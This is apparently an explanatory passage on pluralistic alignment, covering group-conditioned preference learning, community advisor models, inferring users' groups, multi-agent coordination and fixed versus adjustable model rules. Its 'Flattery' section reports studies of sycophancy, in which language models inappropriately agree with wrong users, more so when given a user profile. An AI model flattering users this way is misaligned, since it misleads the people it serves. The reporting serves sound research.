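Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no fixed lottery would beat this policy by more than a small margin in comparisons averaged over any group's members. This is roughly the defining property of a maximal lottery, but it holds within every group at once. The inequality behind Nash learning's welfare guarantee therefore applies to each group separately. At $\beta = 5$, each group's distortion (the welfare from the best fixed lottery for that group divided by the welfare achieved) has an upper limit of 2.53. Ordinary Nash learning guarantees this only for the population as a whole.

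### How much data a small group needs

Let $n_k$ be the expected number of comparisons from group $k$. With high probability, the margin by which any fixed lottery could beat the policy in that group is at most

$$\varepsilon_k = 8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{n_k}} + \frac{8RH}{n_k}$$

With $m$ candidate answers, $R$ is $m-1$ if the algorithm chooses pairs as in step 3, and $m(m-1)/2$ if it chooses them uniformly at random. $H$ grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and also depends on the drift limit and the desired confidence.

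With four answers, ten groups, 95% confidence and no drift limit, the formula requires about 230,000 comparisons from each group to guarantee that no fixed lottery wins by more than 55% to 45%. If the smallest group makes up 1% of users, the total is 23 million comparisons. Adding groups has a far smaller effect. With 1,000 groups instead of ten, each would need a little over 400,000 comparisons.

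These requirements are for a single prompt, so nobody could meet them for everything users ask. The bound is also pessimistic, since the experiments below worked with a few thousand comparisons. A practical system would have to apply what it learned from one prompt to others, which the theory doesn't cover.

More data can't help if the groups are unrelated to what users want. Suppose a developer groups users by whether their account number is odd or even. The policy might still answer the two groups differently, but averaging its answers across the groups gives a fixed lottery with the same welfare. The worst case is therefore no better than with a single lottery for everyone.

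Informative groups can do much better than the worst case. At $\beta = 5$ and with unlimited data, the policy falls short of a group's best fixed lottery by at most 1.53 times the gap between what members would get from their individual favourites and what they would get from that lottery. If the gap is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.08. If all members share a favourite answer and the drift limit allows the model to give it every time, the gap is zero and they lose nothing, even though the comparisons did not record how strongly they felt.

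### Coffee and the blue sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used six overlapping groups. One included everyone, and the others were defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For training, they simulated one comparison from each person's ratings, then used other people's ratings to measure the resulting welfare. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

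| Method | Coffee | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the worst-served group got about 93% of its best achievable welfare under GLHF and 78% under Nash learning. The second row shows that using the groups caused the improvement, since the algorithm is otherwise the same.

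But serving the four coffees at random achieved 89%, so avoiding harm accounted for much of the advantage over Nash learning. The methods that learned one lottery for everyone raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than random selection would have. Random selection did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment, after looking at a tenth of the data, and deliberately included some with unusual tastes. A developer who starts with less informative groups should expect a smaller gain.

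### Community models that advise a general model

GLHF chooses among existing answers. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) describes a system that writes new ones, by letting a large general model consult several small models, each trained on one community's texts. The general model can use their comments in three ways:

- It can summarise all the comments in one answer that covers a range of views.
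- It can pick the comment that best fits a requested value or group, and base its answer on that.
- It can work out how likely it would be to give each answer after reading each comment, then average these probabilities using the communities' shares of the population.

Only the second way answers communities differently. The third produces one distribution for everyone, so the choice of weights matters just as it does for pooled data.

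With this design, a developer can add a neglected community by training one more small model, without retraining the large one. In the tests, answers covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. Gains in imitating particular groups were smaller. When asked how an American demographic group would answer a survey question, ChatGPT matched the group's most common answer 56.4% of the time with the community models and 53.1% without them.

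The six community models in the main tests were trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. These texts show what people in a community write, which may differ from how they want a chatbot to answer.

The method also transfers poorly to health questions. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tested it with seven general models, and six covered fewer values with the community models than without them. ChatGPT's coverage fell from 26.7% to 18.1%. Zhong and colleagues replaced the community models with six personas that an AI system invents for each question, such as a "public health steward" concerned with collective wellbeing. With these personas, five of the seven models covered more values than they did alone. Invented personas are easy to produce and adapt, but nobody from the communities helps create them.

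Other successors present the views to the user differently. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives, which avoids the delay of running many models. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes showing perspectives as separate voices that the user can challenge.

### Knowing, or guessing, who is asking

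GLHF needs to know each user's groups both in training and in use. If users don't say, the system has to guess, and wrong guesses are costly. In the 80–20 example, suppose the system identifies each user's community correctly with probability $q$ and gives the matching answer. Average welfare is then

$$0.32 + 0.66q$$

Giving everyone A yields an average of 0.80, so guessing raises the average only if $q$ is above about 73%. At 70%, the minority would get 0.63 instead of nothing, but the majority's total loss would slightly exceed the minority's total gain.

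Guessing also intrudes on privacy. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer politics, health conditions or sexual orientation from apparently innocent preferences about style and content. People seem to dislike this kind of inference. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries how acceptable they found various ways of personalising a chatbot. Methods that use people's explicit judgments averaged 74 out of 100, while those that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5.

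Personalisation may also affect what people reveal. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people ask chatbots for advice every day for five days. Several changes during the study came mainly from repeated use, but people with personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the rest.

Even when a user's community is labeled correctly, the answers can be wrong for that user, because GLHF's guarantee for each group is an average over its members. If 55% of a community want religious advice and 45% want secular advice, nearly all of them may get religious advice. The 45% may then be worse off than under a general model that ignored their membership, and the system will have treated them as if they held a majority view that they reject.

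Kirk and colleagues tested how much personal information helps. Their participants had all rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. The researchers used those ratings to train two versions of a Llama model. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a short code for each person. A third model received instructions describing the user, either with demographic facts alone or with those facts and a summary of past preferences. Participants saw one answer from each model, without knowing which was which, and chose a favourite.

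| Model | How often people chose its first answer |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a code for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the gain came from training on a varied group of people. Tailoring the model to each person added about three points. After longer conversations, the two trained models were equally likely to rank first, within the margin of error. The descriptions made the answers less popular, mainly because those answers were shorter.

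The comparison probably understates what tailoring could do, because each person had supplied only a few dozen ratings and a model trained on pooled data can still adapt to how a question is worded. But the comparison is still evidence against the assumption that a user's age, gender and job reveal which answer they want. Knowing the user's community might not help much more, since even the best model in Lin and Wei's tests usually failed to pick a named community's favourite comment.

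### Flattery

A model that tries to please each user may learn to agree with users who are wrong, a fault known as *sycophancy*. In *PRISM-X*, the two trained models together scored half a point higher than the others on a ten-point sycophancy scale. That figure combines the individually tailored model with the pooled one, so it doesn't show that tailoring caused the difference. Participants also rated sycophantic answers higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

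Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the source of sycophancy more directly, first checking whether people prefer answers that agree with them. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

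The exceptions depended on who was judging. When users made moral claims that the researchers' AI grader classed as invalid, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Arena voters judged answers to their own questions, which may explain part of the difference. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through the stages of training and likewise gives preference training only a secondary role.

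Telling a model about the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question designed to invite flattery. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question.

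The users were synthetic and the questions were designed to invite flattery, so these numbers don't estimate how often flattery occurs in ordinary use. They are still a reason for caution with community-specific models, because a label such as "member of this church" might push a model to endorse whatever it associates with that church, including factual errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a question calls for factual correction, which would leave it available for questions of tone or taste.

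### Effects on everyone else

The opening example assumed that people care only about the answers they receive. Suppose instead that each person also loses $c$ whenever a member of the other group receives the answer that this person dislikes. Under the group-conditioned policy, everyone gains 1 and loses $c$. Under any fixed lottery, the average person gets half as much:

$$W_{\text{conditioned}} = 1-c \qquad\qquad W_{\text{fixed}} = \tfrac12(1-c)$$

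The group-conditioned policy is better as long as $c$ is below 1, meaning people care more about the answers they get than about the answers other people get. That is probably true for recipes and writing style, but it may be false for advice on abortion or on how to treat a religious minority.

Conflicts also arise when assistants acting for different users draw on the same resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one per person, that could message one another. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three simulated settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

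| Setting | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | Separate agents with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | Above the single agent in groups of 4 or 8 |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In a fourth setting, people shared food orders, restaurant reservations or trips. The single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

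Competition between users was only part of the problem. In the larger computing teams, many agents never acted, and in the clinic, some agents had all the information they needed and still didn't book the patient. The remedies worked by settling who should do what. For the computing budget, this meant adding a lead agent instructed to put the most valuable work first, and for the clinic, telling every agent to book urgent patients the same day.

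The agents in these teams weren't trained on different communities' preferences, so the experiment measures what is lost by dividing responsibility. It is still relevant to community-specific assistants, because they would divide responsibility in the same way whenever they acted on shared resources.

Uniform behaviour can also cause failures. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents in groups of nine each chose which service to send a request to. In two models, groups did markedly better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often overall. Identical inputs led too many agents to make the same choice.

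### Fixed limits and adjustable defaults

The usual compromise, which Gârbacea also favours, is to set the same rules for everyone on matters such as accuracy and safety, and to let style vary. Gârbacea puts value-laden topics in a middle category, where a model could adapt to the user only with safeguards.

OpenAI's published rules have a similar structure. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor the companies building on OpenAI's models can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. A hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb, while a user can override the default against abuse by asking for a comic insult. OpenAI allows more variation in truthfulness than Gârbacea would, because truthfulness is also a default, though only an explicit instruction can change it.

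The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on judgment. It explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and reserves absolute rules, or "hard constraints", for a few high-stakes cases. One such rule is never to give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

A two-layer design can remove a conflict when each community cares only about its own members' answers and those answers don't harm anyone else. A religious user and a secular user who both write about a bereavement can each get the reply they want. The system still has to determine which reply to give each user. Users who haven't expressed a preference all get the same default answer, so choosing it requires a rule for combining what different people want.

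Other conflicts become disputes over what belongs in the fixed layer. A community that regards blasphemy as an injury can set its own assistant to refuse jokes about its prophet, but its complaint is about the jokes other people receive. It wants a fixed rule, while a community that sees such jokes as a matter of taste wants an adjustable default. Fixing only the rules that prevent harm to others wouldn't settle this, because the two communities disagree about whether the jokes do harm.

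The fixed layer applies to everyone, so choosing it is a collective choice, and the result depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose ten communities each have an independent 80% chance of supporting any proposed limit. Only 11% of proposals pass if all ten communities must agree, but 97% pass if six are enough, and practically all pass if one is enough. A developer will prefer a low threshold to protect communities from each other, or a high one to protect their freedom.

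The companies currently make these decisions themselves. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its rules, and staff from several departments approve the final version after considering public feedback. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's document doesn't specify who must approve changes to it, though he agrees that it is too early to make the document hard to amend.

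Even fixed rules can treat groups differently. OpenAI's rules include extra safeguards for users under 18, which work only if the system can identify those users. They also forbid behaviour that would break the law, which varies by country. Some researchers would let the limits vary too. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes earlier work in which users specify their own safety requirements and the model adjusts what it refuses without retraining. That would satisfy more communities when a refusal protects only the user, but it can't work for limits meant to protect other people from the user, because the user chooses the settings.
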